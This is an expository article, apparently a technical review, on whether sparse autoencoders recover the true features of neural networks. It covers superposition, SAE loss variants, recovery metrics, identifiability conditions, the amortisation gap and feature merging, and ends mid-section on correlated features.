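# Do sparse autoencoders find a model's true features? Tests with known and assumed ground truth

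## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what counts as a true feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. An activation is the vector of numbers that the larger network computes at one layer for one input. The SAE reconstructs each activation from a few parts chosen from many. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what networks compute by examining their internals. Researchers hope that people can name the parts and that the larger network itself uses them.

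The second hope is hard to check because nobody has a list of the correct parts of a large language model. Researchers therefore test SAEs where they have such a list, or think they do: on artificial data they built from known components, on networks that play board games, and on language tasks for which they supply the concepts themselves. They call the list the ground truth and score the SAE against it.

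### Features as directions

A single neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation, is often a poor unit for studying a network, even though it is the obvious one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

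The alternative is to look for features. A feature is a property that the data contain or the model represents, for example "this text is in French", and the usual assumption is that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. On that assumption an activation $a$ is a weighted sum,

$$a \approx b + \sum_i c_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ says how strongly the feature is present and $b$ is a constant offset. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a mechanical reason to expect it: a typical layer is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, which it could not do with a more tangled encoding.

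In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which they suit only some. They find good support for the weak version, and enough counterexamples to call the hypothesis a useful approximation rather than a law. The design of an SAE is closer to the strong version, whatever its user believes, because its output is always a sum of directions. If a network stores something along a curve, an SAE can at best cover the curve with several straight pieces.

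### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. A network that stores three features in two dimensions has to let their directions overlap, and this is superposition: more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in toy models, small networks trained on artificial features. For three features that are equally important and equally rare, they conclude, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

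$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength 2. The activation is then (2, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The correct readout is 2, 0 and 0, so the two −1s are interference. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, removes them and makes the readout exact. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same triangle in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and show that this holds at any strength, as long as only one feature is present at a time.

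Adding the second feature with strength 1 moves the activation to (1.5, 0.87) and changes the readouts to 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The first feature's readout is now too low, and the second's is zero even though the feature is present. If all three features are present with equal strength, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no features are present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

So superposition is worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one input. (Superposition is much easier in higher dimensions than in two, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.) Sparsity also gives an unsupervised method a chance of finding the features. If the features are rare and we plot thousands of activations from the triangle, most of the nonzero points fall on three rays from the origin. Someone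 could find those rays without knowing what the features mean.

The idea that large language models work this way is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. Finding interpretable directions with an SAE is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

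### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns the activation $a$ into a vector $z$, usually a much longer one, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat a$:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a ReLU or a similar function. Each latent $j$ has an activation value $z_j$, the $j$-th entry of $z$, and a decoder direction $w_j$, the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder directions form the learned dictionary, and the average number of latents active on an input is called L0. (Many papers call the latents "features", which assumes what these tests are meant to check.) The dictionary can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on one layer of 512 neurons.

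The training loss, in the general form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give, is

$$\text{loss}=\|\hat a-a\|^2+\lambda\,\mathcal S(z)+\alpha\,\mathcal A.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises a lack of sparsity, and the optional third helps to keep latents from going dead (never firing). None of the terms depends on the true directions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, therefore treat recovery of a specified structure as an endpoint that researchers have to measure separately. SAEs rely on the assumption that the true directions give the sparse description of the activations with the lowest loss. If another dictionary has a lower loss, training will favour that one.

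The second gap is in the encoder. Finding the exact sparse combination that produced a given vector is NP-hard in general, but the encoder has only one linear map and one nonlinearity. Bricken and colleagues see some benefit in this limit, because a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself could not recover, since its layers are about as simple as the encoder. Still, an SAE with a good dictionary can assign the wrong latents to a particular input.

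The common variants differ mostly in how they keep $z$ sparse. The L1 version sets $\mathcal S$ to the sum of the latents' activation values, which also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each input. BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ inputs, so a complicated input can have more than $k$ active latents and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Matryoshka SAEs order the dictionary by using a loss that adds up the reconstruction errors of nested prefixes (say, the first hundred latents, then the first thousand, then all of them). Each prefix has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the early latents tend to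 represent common, general concepts.

Researchers usually hold each $w_j$ to length 1. Without that constraint, an L1 SAE could lower its penalty by shrinking every $z_j$ and lengthening every $w_j$ to match, without making the $z_j$ any sparser.

### How to score a match

When the ground truth is a set of directions, scoring starts from cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

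which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. How impressive a value is depends on the dimension $D$. The typical cosine between two random directions shrinks like $1/\sqrt D$, so 0.5 is unremarkable in a plane and very hard to get by luck in a space of several hundred dimensions.

Two summaries turn many cosines into one score. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) takes each of the $N$ true directions, finds the latent closest to it, and averages:

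$$\text{MMCS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(d_i,w_j).$$

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent to count only once. A procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of latents and true directions with the largest total similarity, and the score is the average over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{pairs}}|\cos(d_i,w_j)|,$$

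with $L$ the number of latents.

A small case shows how far these can diverge. Let the true features be "green", "circle" and "large", lying along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and let an SAE have learned three latents, A, B and C. The cosines are:

| | A = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | B = (0, 0, 1) | C = (0, 0.28, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| circle | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 |
| large | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

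Latent A stands for something like "green circle", which makes it a composed feature, a learned direction for a combination of true features. B and C are near-duplicates for "large". For MMCS, the best cosines are 0.80 for green, 0.60 for circle and 1.00 for large, so the mean is 0.80, with A counted for both green and circle. MCC uses the best of the six possible one-to-one pairings, which matches green with A, circle with C and large with B. The total is 0.80 + 0.28 + 1.00 = 2.08, for a score of 0.69. Averaging each latent's cosine with its nearest true direction would instead give (0.80 + 1.00 + 0.96)/3 = 0.92, even though the dictionary has no latent for circles.

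MCC also has a limitation. Because it divides by the smaller of $L$ and $N$, three perfect latents score 1.0 against a thousand true features. The name "mean max absolute cosine similarity" can mislead, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso apply it to the true directions alone, comparing each with its nearest neighbour, to measure how much superposition the data contain. For the triangle above, it would be 0.5 regardless of what an SAE had learned.

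Explained variance leaves the directions out of it and asks how good the copy is:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|a-\hat a\|_2^2}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}.$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and an SAE that always returns the average activation scores 0. A dictionary of wrong directions can score well if enough latents are active at once.

The remaining measures treat a latent as a detector and compare when it fires with when a feature is present. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. If "green" is present on 60 inputs and a latent fires on 40, of which 30 are green, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6.

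AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the latent's value is higher on a random input with the feature than on a random input without it. Ties count half, so chance performance is 0.5. When a feature is rare, AUROC can be high even if most of the inputs on which the latent fires lack the feature. For example, if a feature is present on 10 of 1,000 inputs and a latent fires, always at the same value, on those 10 and on 40 others, its AUROC is about 0.98, but its precision is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33.

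### Linear probes

A linear probe is the supervised counterpart of a latent. The researcher chooses a concept, labels inputs as having it or lacking it, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activation. Like a latent, the trained probe has a direction, but the researcher chose in advance which concept it should detect. An SAE is trained without labels, and its limited number of latents has to represent whatever the activations contain. If a probe predicts a concept well but no latent tracks it, the information was in the activations and the SAE did not isolate it in a single latent.

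A probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence than it may seem. Barez and colleagues stress that the probe may be reading something merely correlated with the concept, and that later layers may never use the information. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how far its accuracy falls. If it hardly falls, the original accuracy reflects the probe's own ability to learn labels more than what the network represents.

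A bad score is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can make a feature look partly absent when it is present. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single dimension stores two independent features, one pointing up and the other down. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of either.

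### Three meanings of "true"

The word "feature" has several meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, a component inside the network, from the content, a property of the input such as positive sentiment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of internal object that are called features (neurons, directions, entries of an SAE's dictionary, and nodes of a circuit). It contrasts these with the term's use in causal representation learning, where the ground truth is the set of factors that produced the observations.

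A true feature can be one that generated the data. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a program draws which features are present, draws a strength for each, and adds up their directions. The researcher therefore knows the true features by construction, as in the first recovery experiments, which is possible only with synthetic data. But the vectors come from a formula rather than a model, so the other two meanings of "true feature" don't apply.

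A true feature can also mean one that a model represents as a unit, which is the hardest meaning to establish. Elhage and colleagues observe that "cat" and "car" seem to be two features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture. Yet if a probe can read "cat" and "car" linearly, it can also read their sum, so a probe's success doesn't show whether it has read a unit or a mixture. Shi and colleagues include this distinction in a scale of claims, where reading a feature's value and identifying its direction are separate levels, and the first does not imply the second. In a toy network trained on synthetic features, a researcher can find each feature's direction in the weights, because each input feature has its own column and that column is its direction. A column of length zero means that the network dropped the feature.

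We have no such column for a language model. Elhage and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as similar directions appearing in separately trained models. Bricken and colleagues found evidence of this kind and took it as a hint that features exist beyond individual models, but they are agnostic about whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

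Or it can be one that the model uses, in the sense that the output depends on it. Barez and colleagues put this into their definition of a feature. Only interventions bear on it. A researcher can erase a direction from the activation, or copy its value over from another input, and see whether the output changes as the concept predicts. With an SAE the edit needs some care, because swapping the activation for its reconstruction changes the output even when nobody has touched a latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the reconstruction error in place and adding only the difference that the edit makes:

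$$a'=a+W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z).$$

Even a clean edit can mislead us about which features a model uses. In one constructed counterexample, the edited direction has two parts. The first correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output, while the second affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit carries a signal from the first part to the second, which changes the answer by a route that the model was not using. The opposite error also happens, because if a model has a backup pathway, removing a feature that it does use may not change the answer.

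Labels from board games and language tasks don't fit neatly into these meanings. A label such as "there is a black disc on this square" is a fact about the game. It does not show that a network trained on game records (OthelloGPT is the best-known) represents that fact as a unit or relies on it, and researchers need probes and interventions to argue for either. This distinction matters most when an SAE fails to find a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues name four possible causes of such a failure: the choice of representation, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data and the encoding procedure. With synthetic data, the feature is known to exist, so a researcher can vary these one at a time, but a trained model may never have had the concept as one of its units.

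## Recovering known directions from synthetic data

A direct way to test an SAE is to generate activations from chosen directions, train the SAE on them, and check whether it recovers those directions. In December 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, published such a test as an interim report, *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. They weren't sure it would work, because an SAE could reconstruct the data well using directions that have little to do with the ones that generated it, but theirs recovered nearly all of the true directions.

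### Building the data

The data have 256 dimensions and are built from 512 feature directions drawn uniformly at random from the unit sphere, so there are twice as many features as dimensions. Each data point is a weighted sum of about 5 of these directions on average, with each weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Features in a real network presumably don't all fire equally often or independently, so the authors set the firing probabilities in three steps:

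1. They drew a random covariance matrix and took a sample from the multivariate normal distribution that it defines. They then converted each coordinate of the sample into its position on the standard normal cumulative distribution. This gives every feature a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers of some features tend to rise and fall together.
2. They made these numbers decay exponentially with the feature's index, so that features early in the list fire often and later ones rarely.
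3. They rescaled everything so that an average of 5 features are present at a time.

Each feature then turns on at random with the resulting probability. Features are independent once these probabilities are set, so the correlation is rather weak, as a reader of the report pointed out. The data therefore lack the tightly linked pairs that SAEs tend to merge into composed features.

The geometry also makes the features easier to recover. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/16, compared with 0.5 in the triangle of the previous section. If a feature appears alongside four others, they shift its readout by about 0.07 (root mean square), while its own strength averages 0.5.

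### The band of workable penalties

The SAE is the standard L1 design without a decoder bias. With $J$ latents and penalty coefficient $\alpha$, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{256}\,\|a-\hat a\|^2+\frac{\alpha}{J}\sum_{j} z_j .$$

The measure of recovery was mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). A random dictionary of 512 directions would score about 0.2 in this space, so a value near 1 can't be due to chance.

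With 512 latents, recovery was good for $\alpha$ between about 0.03 and 0.3. Too few latents fire when $\alpha$ is higher. When it is lower, so many fire that the SAE can reconstruct the data very well with the wrong directions.

With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, recovery was almost complete for dictionaries with between 1 and 8 times as many latents as features, and it declined only slowly as the dictionary grew. This is useful because nobody knows how many features a real network has, and it seems safe to overestimate the number.

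MMCS is less useful to someone who has to read the dictionary afterwards, because a dictionary of 4,096 latents could contain 512 correct ones and 3,584 duplicates or useless ones and still score 1. The paper acknowledges that the metric misses duplicates. This hardly matters on synthetic data, where researchers can pick out the correct latents by comparing them with the true features, but they can't do that with a language model.

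Larger dictionaries also needed larger values of $\alpha$, which is partly an artefact of the loss. Because the penalty is divided by $J$, an SAE with 8 times as many latents is penalised an eighth as much for each unit of activation, unless $\alpha$ rises to compensate. A reader suspected something like this from the plot. Sharkey and his co-authors at first defended the division as keeping the two settings independent, but Sharkey later called it "pretty silly". The number of features in the data stays the same when the dictionary grows, so there is no reason to weaken the penalty.

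*Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduces the toy result with public code (the original code was proprietary) and mentions further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

### Right directions, wrong values

MMCS compares directions, so it can't detect errors in how strongly the latents fire. The L1 penalty causes such an error even in the easiest case. One reader of the report imagined an SAE with a single latent that has to reconstruct the number 2, with a loss equal to the squared error plus the size of the guess:

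$$(2-x)^2+x .$$

The loss $(2-x)^2 + x$ has derivative $-2(2-x)+1$, which is zero at $x=1.5$. The loss is $0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75$ there, compared with 2 at the correct value, $x=2$. So the SAE gets a lower loss by outputting a value that is too low.

Minimising $(c-x)^2+\lambda x$ gives $x=c-\lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, so all values above that threshold drop by the same amount. In the loss that Sharkey and colleagues used, with 512 latents, the drop is $\alpha/4$ for a feature that is active alone and has a latent pointing exactly along it. Across the workable range of $\alpha$, the drop is between 0.0075 and 0.075, which is small next to an average strength of 0.5. Shrinkage doesn't stop an SAE from finding directions here, but a dictionary can score close to 1 on MMCS even when its latents all activate slightly too weakly.

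### Three checks that need no ground truth

Researchers cannot compute MMCS against the true features of a real network. Sharkey and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of a good penalty and dictionary size, and tested them on the toy data, where they could check whether the signs identified the right values.

Dead latents are one sign that the dictionary is too large or the penalty too strong. A latent counted as dead if it had not fired in the last 500 training batches. Dead latents almost never appeared when the dictionary had at most as many latents as there were true features. The largest dictionary without dead latents had 512 latents, exactly the number of true features. The largest penalty that produced no dead latents at that size was $\alpha\approx0.18$, well inside the good band.

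Another is what the authors call loss stickiness. As $\alpha$ rises, the reconstruction error stays roughly constant for a while and then jumps. The sparsity loss also stays flat for a while, then falls to zero because nothing fires any more. MMCS is high where the two flat stretches overlap. The combined plot showing this is hard to read, and the authors admit that it's a difficult way to pick a dictionary size.

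The most interesting check compares dictionaries of different sizes with each other. It rests on the idea that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two SAEs with different random starts should agree only if both are right. The authors compute MMCS with the smaller dictionary in place of the true directions, and they reason through four cases:

- If both dictionaries have the true size, both learn the true directions and the agreement is as high as it can be.
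- A dictionary that is too small has to learn mixtures, which lowers the agreement.
- When only the larger dictionary is too big, its spare latents don't count, because the comparison picks out the best match for each latent of the smaller one.
- When both are too big, the smaller one's spare latents do count, and they pull the average down.

The agreement should therefore peak where the smaller dictionary has the true size, and the authors report that on the toy data it did.

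This argument is incomplete because a dictionary that is too small may learn only the most common true features, a possibility the paper mentions in passing. It would then agree very well with every larger dictionary while missing many true features. Agreement could also be high because all the SAEs minimise the same loss and so make the same mistake. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives an example in which an SAE's L0 is too low, and a dictionary that mixes correlated features therefore reconstructs the data better than the correct one. It also introduces a check for an L0 that is too low, based on how training activations project onto the decoder directions.

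### The plots for a language model

The paper then repeated the exercise on a six-layer, 31-million-parameter language model trained for the study on Wikipedia text. The SAEs took as input the 1,024-dimensional activations of the model's MLP layers (the part of each block that processes one token position at a time).

The model's plots did not look like those from the toy data, as they should have if the toy data were a good stand-in. In the second layer, which the paper describes as roughly representative, even the largest dictionary, with 102,400 latents, had no dead latents. The loss plot had a sharp drop at around 1,000 latents and a flat region at around 32,000, but none of the peaks that had marked good settings on the toy data. The agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. These plots could support a feature count of 1,000, 32,000 or more than 100,000.

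The authors listed what might explain the mismatch:

- The SAEs were too small for the number of features in the model.
- Training ended before the directions had settled, even though the losses had almost stopped falling.
- The model has no consistent true directions, and a feature is better described by a spread of directions than by one.
- Background noise in the activations makes the features harder to learn.
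- The toy directions have negative entries, while MLP activations are mostly positive.
- The toy data contain only twice as many features as dimensions, and the model may have far more.
- The toy data have the wrong statistics, for example too little variation in how often features fire.

If the model has no consistent directions, changing the settings would not help. Under the other explanations, the problem is in the toy data or the training run rather than the method.

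Because no latents were dead, the authors also suggested, with heavy qualifications, that the model holds over 100,000 features in superposition. They put this at more than 400 features per dimension of the model's 256-dimensional residual stream, the running vector that passes between layers. (It would be about 100 per dimension of the MLP layer.) They warned that if larger models had similar ratios, extracting the features might cost more than training the model.

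The evidence for this number was very weak. Latents take time to die during training, so an undertrained SAE can have few dead latents whatever the number of features. The paper raises this possibility for the model's first layer. Dividing the penalty by $J$ also makes it 200 times weaker per unit of activation with 102,400 latents than with 512 at the same $\alpha$, and the toy experiments had shown that a weak penalty produces fewer dead latents.

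Sharkey later listed the figure among his regrets about the report because he thought many people had read too much into it despite the caveats. He also called the language-model results underwhelming and strongly suspected undertraining.

A follow-up report, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023), supports him on that. It describes SAEs trained on a tiny language model, with a residual stream of 16 dimensions and MLP layers of 64. This time the plots looked much more like the toy plots. The authors very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per dimension, of which roughly 600 were easy to label. One fired on a full stop right after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". They attributed the earlier mismatch to severely undertrained SAEs.

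I expect undertraining explains much of it, but the follow-up can't settle this because it changed the model as well as the training. Matching plots also show only that the SAEs behave as they would if there were a fixed set of directions to find. Sharkey himself came to doubt that the directions SAEs find reflect the network's own ontology.

### When the activations fix the directions

A method can recover the true features only if the activations single out one dictionary. Suppose four features lie in a plane, along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and only one is present at a time. An SAE with latents in exactly these directions reconstructs every activation perfectly. It still does if we rotate its whole dictionary by 45 degrees, but each activation then needs two latents instead of one. For an activation of length 1, the true dictionary uses one latent at 1, and the rotated one uses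 two at about 0.71, which sum to 1.41. Since both have zero reconstruction error, only the sparsity term favours the true dictionary.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write the general problem as $X=HV$. Each row of $X$ is an activation, each row of $V$ is a feature's direction, and $H$ holds the strengths, which are non-negative and mostly zero. The researcher sees only $X$, and many pairs of $H$ and $V$ can produce it. Even in the best case the order and scale of the features remain arbitrary. The classical theory of dictionary learning and compressed sensing rules out the other alternatives under conditions that come down to these:

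- **Few features are present at once.** For $K$ features present out of $N$, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the requirement that the number of dimensions exceed a constant times $K\log(N/K)$.
- **The directions are different enough.** Every small group of them has to be close to perpendicular, so that the map from strengths to activations roughly preserves the length of any sparse vector. This is the restricted isometry property. Two codes with $K$ nonzero entries differ in at most $2K$ places, and if the map preserves the length of that difference, they can't produce the same activation.
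- **The features vary separately.** If "green" and "circle" always occur together at equal strength, the data contain only their sum, and no method can split it.
- **The method finds the exact sparse solution**, and it has enough data to do so.

The toy data of Sharkey and colleagues have 256 dimensions, and $K\ln(N/K)$ is 5 × ln(512/5), or about 23. The constant factor is unspecified, but 256 is about 11 times 23, so the good recovery is less surprising than it looked in 2022.

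Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested SAEs closer to the limit of recovery, using directions that small networks had learned. The networks compressed 64 features, each present 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For each size, they trained two networks from different random starts and gave each its own TopK SAE. With 32 neurons, the latents of the two SAEs matched each other closely, far better than the neurons of the two networks did. With 8 neurons, the latents matched less well than the neurons. About 6.4 features are present at a time, so $K\ln(N/K)$, a rough estimate of the number of neurons needed to recover them, is about 15, which is above 8 and below 32. Longon, Klindt and Khosla suspect instead that the latents matched poorly because the two 8-neuron networks had kept different features.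 Under either explanation, the two SAEs had fewer features in common to recover.

### What a one-step encoder cannot do

An SAE does not meet the last of the classical conditions, because its encoder computes a code in one step instead of searching for the best sparse code for each input, as the classical methods do. The difference in quality between the encoder's code and the best sparse code is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap can't be zero if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be present at once, even when the classical conditions guarantee that a search would succeed.

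The triangle shows why. With strengths 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, an encoder that reads along the true directions returns 1.5, 0 and 0. A search for the sparsest non-negative combination that gives the same activation returns the correct 2, 1 and 0. Because the directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ add up to zero, adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the activation. The only candidates are therefore $(2+t,\,1+t,\,t)$ with $t\ge 0$, and the sparsest has $t=0$.

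No other choice of encoder weights fixes this. To read the first feature correctly whenever it appears with the second, the encoder's linear map must give 1 on $d_1$ and 0 on $d_2$. To read it correctly alongside the third, the map must also give 0 on $d_3$. But the three directions sum to zero, so a linear map's values on them must also sum to zero, and these sum to 1. A ReLU can't help, because the required readouts are positive and a ReLU doesn't change positive numbers.

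O'Neill and colleagues point out that their theorem covers all sparse signals at once, so it doesn't contradict earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders succeed near a good starting point or on data from a particular distribution. They also report that encoders with more layers infer the codes better with little extra computation. They found this on synthetic data and on activations of the language model GPT-2, where they judged the codes by interpretability. The limit still applies to the standard design, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) includes it in its formal definition of an SAE.

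*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that SAEs trained on synthetic data learned wrong directions, so giving them a better encoder after training was not enough. The data had 50 to 200 features, of which 3, 5 or 10 were present at a time. SAEs did far worse than methods that solve for each input separately, even with enough dimensions for exact recovery. Replacing the SAE's encoder with an iterative solver, while keeping its dictionary, did not close the gap to a method that had used the solver to learn its own dictionary. A likely reason is that the decoder adapts during training to whatever codes the encoder supplies.

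This result is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect recovery of directions in 2022. The difference may be partly due to density, since between 1.5% and 20% of the features are present at a time in these data, compared with about 1% in the data of Sharkey and colleagues.

### A proof of failure and a proof of success

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Chen and colleagues prove that an SAE training algorithm recovers all the true features. Both papers assume sparse, non-negative features in superposition, so their results look contradictory.

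Cui and colleagues analyse a stripped-down SAE. Its encoder and decoder share their weights, and it has no biases and no L1 penalty. The features are independent, and each is absent with probability $S$. Their directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in toy models. With $W$ for the matrix whose columns are the true directions, the first theorem states that an SAE with those same directions minimises the loss. By MMCS this SAE would score a perfect 1. What Cui and colleagues count as failure is in the values, which come out as

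$$z=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x)$$

and generally differ from the true strengths $x$. In their example with the triangle, strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and 0. In another example, two features point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. The authors call these effects feature vanishing and feature shrinking. L1 plays no part in them, since there is no penalty in the loss.

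These examples are a slightly unfair test of SAEs, because every feature is present at once and no decoding method could recover the correct strengths. The triangle gives the same activation for strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 as for 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so even a perfect search for sparse codes would return the second set. Only the rest of the error, from 0.4, 0.2, 0 down to 0.3, 0, 0, comes from the encoder. Cui and colleagues trace the general problem to the loss. If $e$ is the vector of errors in the strengths, the SAE's loss is $\|We\|^2$, but recovery depends on $\|e\|^2$. An equal error in all three strengths of the triangle makes $We$ zero, so it adds nothing to the loss.

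As $S$ approaches 1, nearly every nonempty input has just one feature. If no two directions have a positive dot product, the ReLU then removes all the interference and the values are exact. Cui and colleagues also state that, in this limit, the solution is unique when the SAE has as many latents as features.

Because the loss has no penalty, these theorems do not always hold. In the plane with four features along the axes, the dictionary turned by 45 degrees also has zero loss, so the true dictionary is not the only solution. The claim that the true directions minimise the loss also fails in some of the cases it is meant to cover. Four latents along the positive and negative axes can reconstruct any activation in a plane perfectly, so an SAE with room for a fourth latent can reach a lower loss than the true triangle of features whenever two of those features overlap. Sharkey and colleagues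 had already seen this problem in practice, when a weak penalty gave them low reconstruction error but poor recovery.

The geometry is also restrictive, because a space of $D$ dimensions has room for at most $2D$ directions with no positive dot products between them. The synthetic experiment of Cui and colleagues has 200 features in 20 dimensions, so it can't satisfy that condition unless most of the features have been dropped. The average number of true features that activate the same latent in that experiment falls as the features become sparser, which fits their general conclusion but doesn't test the theorems very closely.

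They also propose a remedy that gives more weight in the loss to activation dimensions that seem to hold fewer features. On the language model Pythia-160M, it improved interpretability, scored by how well another model can explain the latents, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Pythia has no known features to compare against, so this result doesn't show whether recovery improved.

Chen and colleagues replace the L1 penalty with a method that adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires about as often as intended and doesn't die. They prove that a version of this algorithm recovers every feature when the data follow their model $X=HV$ and the features and their sparsity meet further conditions. In the proof, they start with a very wide SAE, where some latent is likely to begin usefully close to each true direction, and then track how training improves the alignment.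 They believe this is the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm.

The main differences are easier to see side by side, with the 2022 experiment for comparison:

| | Sharkey and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of result | Experiment | Theorems about the lowest loss | Theorem about training |
| Encoder bias | Learned | None | Adjusted to control firing |
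| Source of sparsity | L1 penalty | ReLU only | The bias |
| Features present at once | About 5 of 512 | One, in the limit where recovery holds | Several, but few relative to the total |
| What has to match | Directions | Strengths on every input | Directions |

The last row resolves most of the contradiction. An SAE can learn every direction correctly and still compute the wrong strengths when features overlap, as we would expect from the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues.

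The bias explains much of the rest. In the toy data of Sharkey and colleagues, when five other features are present, the readout for an absent feature is typically about 0.08 in size and is positive about half the time. Without a bias, the absent feature's latent would fire on every positive readout. A bias of −0.25 would prevent almost all of this firing while still letting the latent respond to most occurrences of its feature. The latents can then keep their separate directions even when several features are present at once. However, the latents miss weak occurrences and the remaining values need correcting, so this isn't the exact recovery that Cui and colleagues ask for.

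Neither proof applies directly to a language model, where nobody can check the assumptions about how the activations arise. Chen and colleagues did run an extended version of their algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They report that it matches the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and learns more consistent latents across runs than TopK. Like the agreement between dictionaries that Sharkey and colleagues measured, this consistency doesn't establish that the latents are correct, because SAEs that share a loss can agree on the wrong directions.

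## Features that occur together are merged or mixed

In the synthetic data of the previous section, features turned on almost independently, but features of text are correlated. For example, a passage about topology is also mathematical prose, and it is very unlikely to be French poetry. When features are correlated, either term of the loss can make a wrong dictionary score better than the true one. The sparsity term can be lower when a single latent represents a whole combination of features, and the reconstruction term can be lower when latents mix in a little of the other features that tend to occur with their main one.

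### One latent for a common pair

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that sparsity can favor giving a combination of features its own latent. Suppose a layer has three features and the SAE has three latents. The first two features are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. With the true dictionary, two latents fire whenever the first two features occur together. The SAE could instead use one latent for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for the pair, so that only one latent fires in each case. The encoder can use negative weights to switch off the first two latents when both features are present. This leaves no latent for the third feature, so the SAE fails to reconstruct it whenever it appears.

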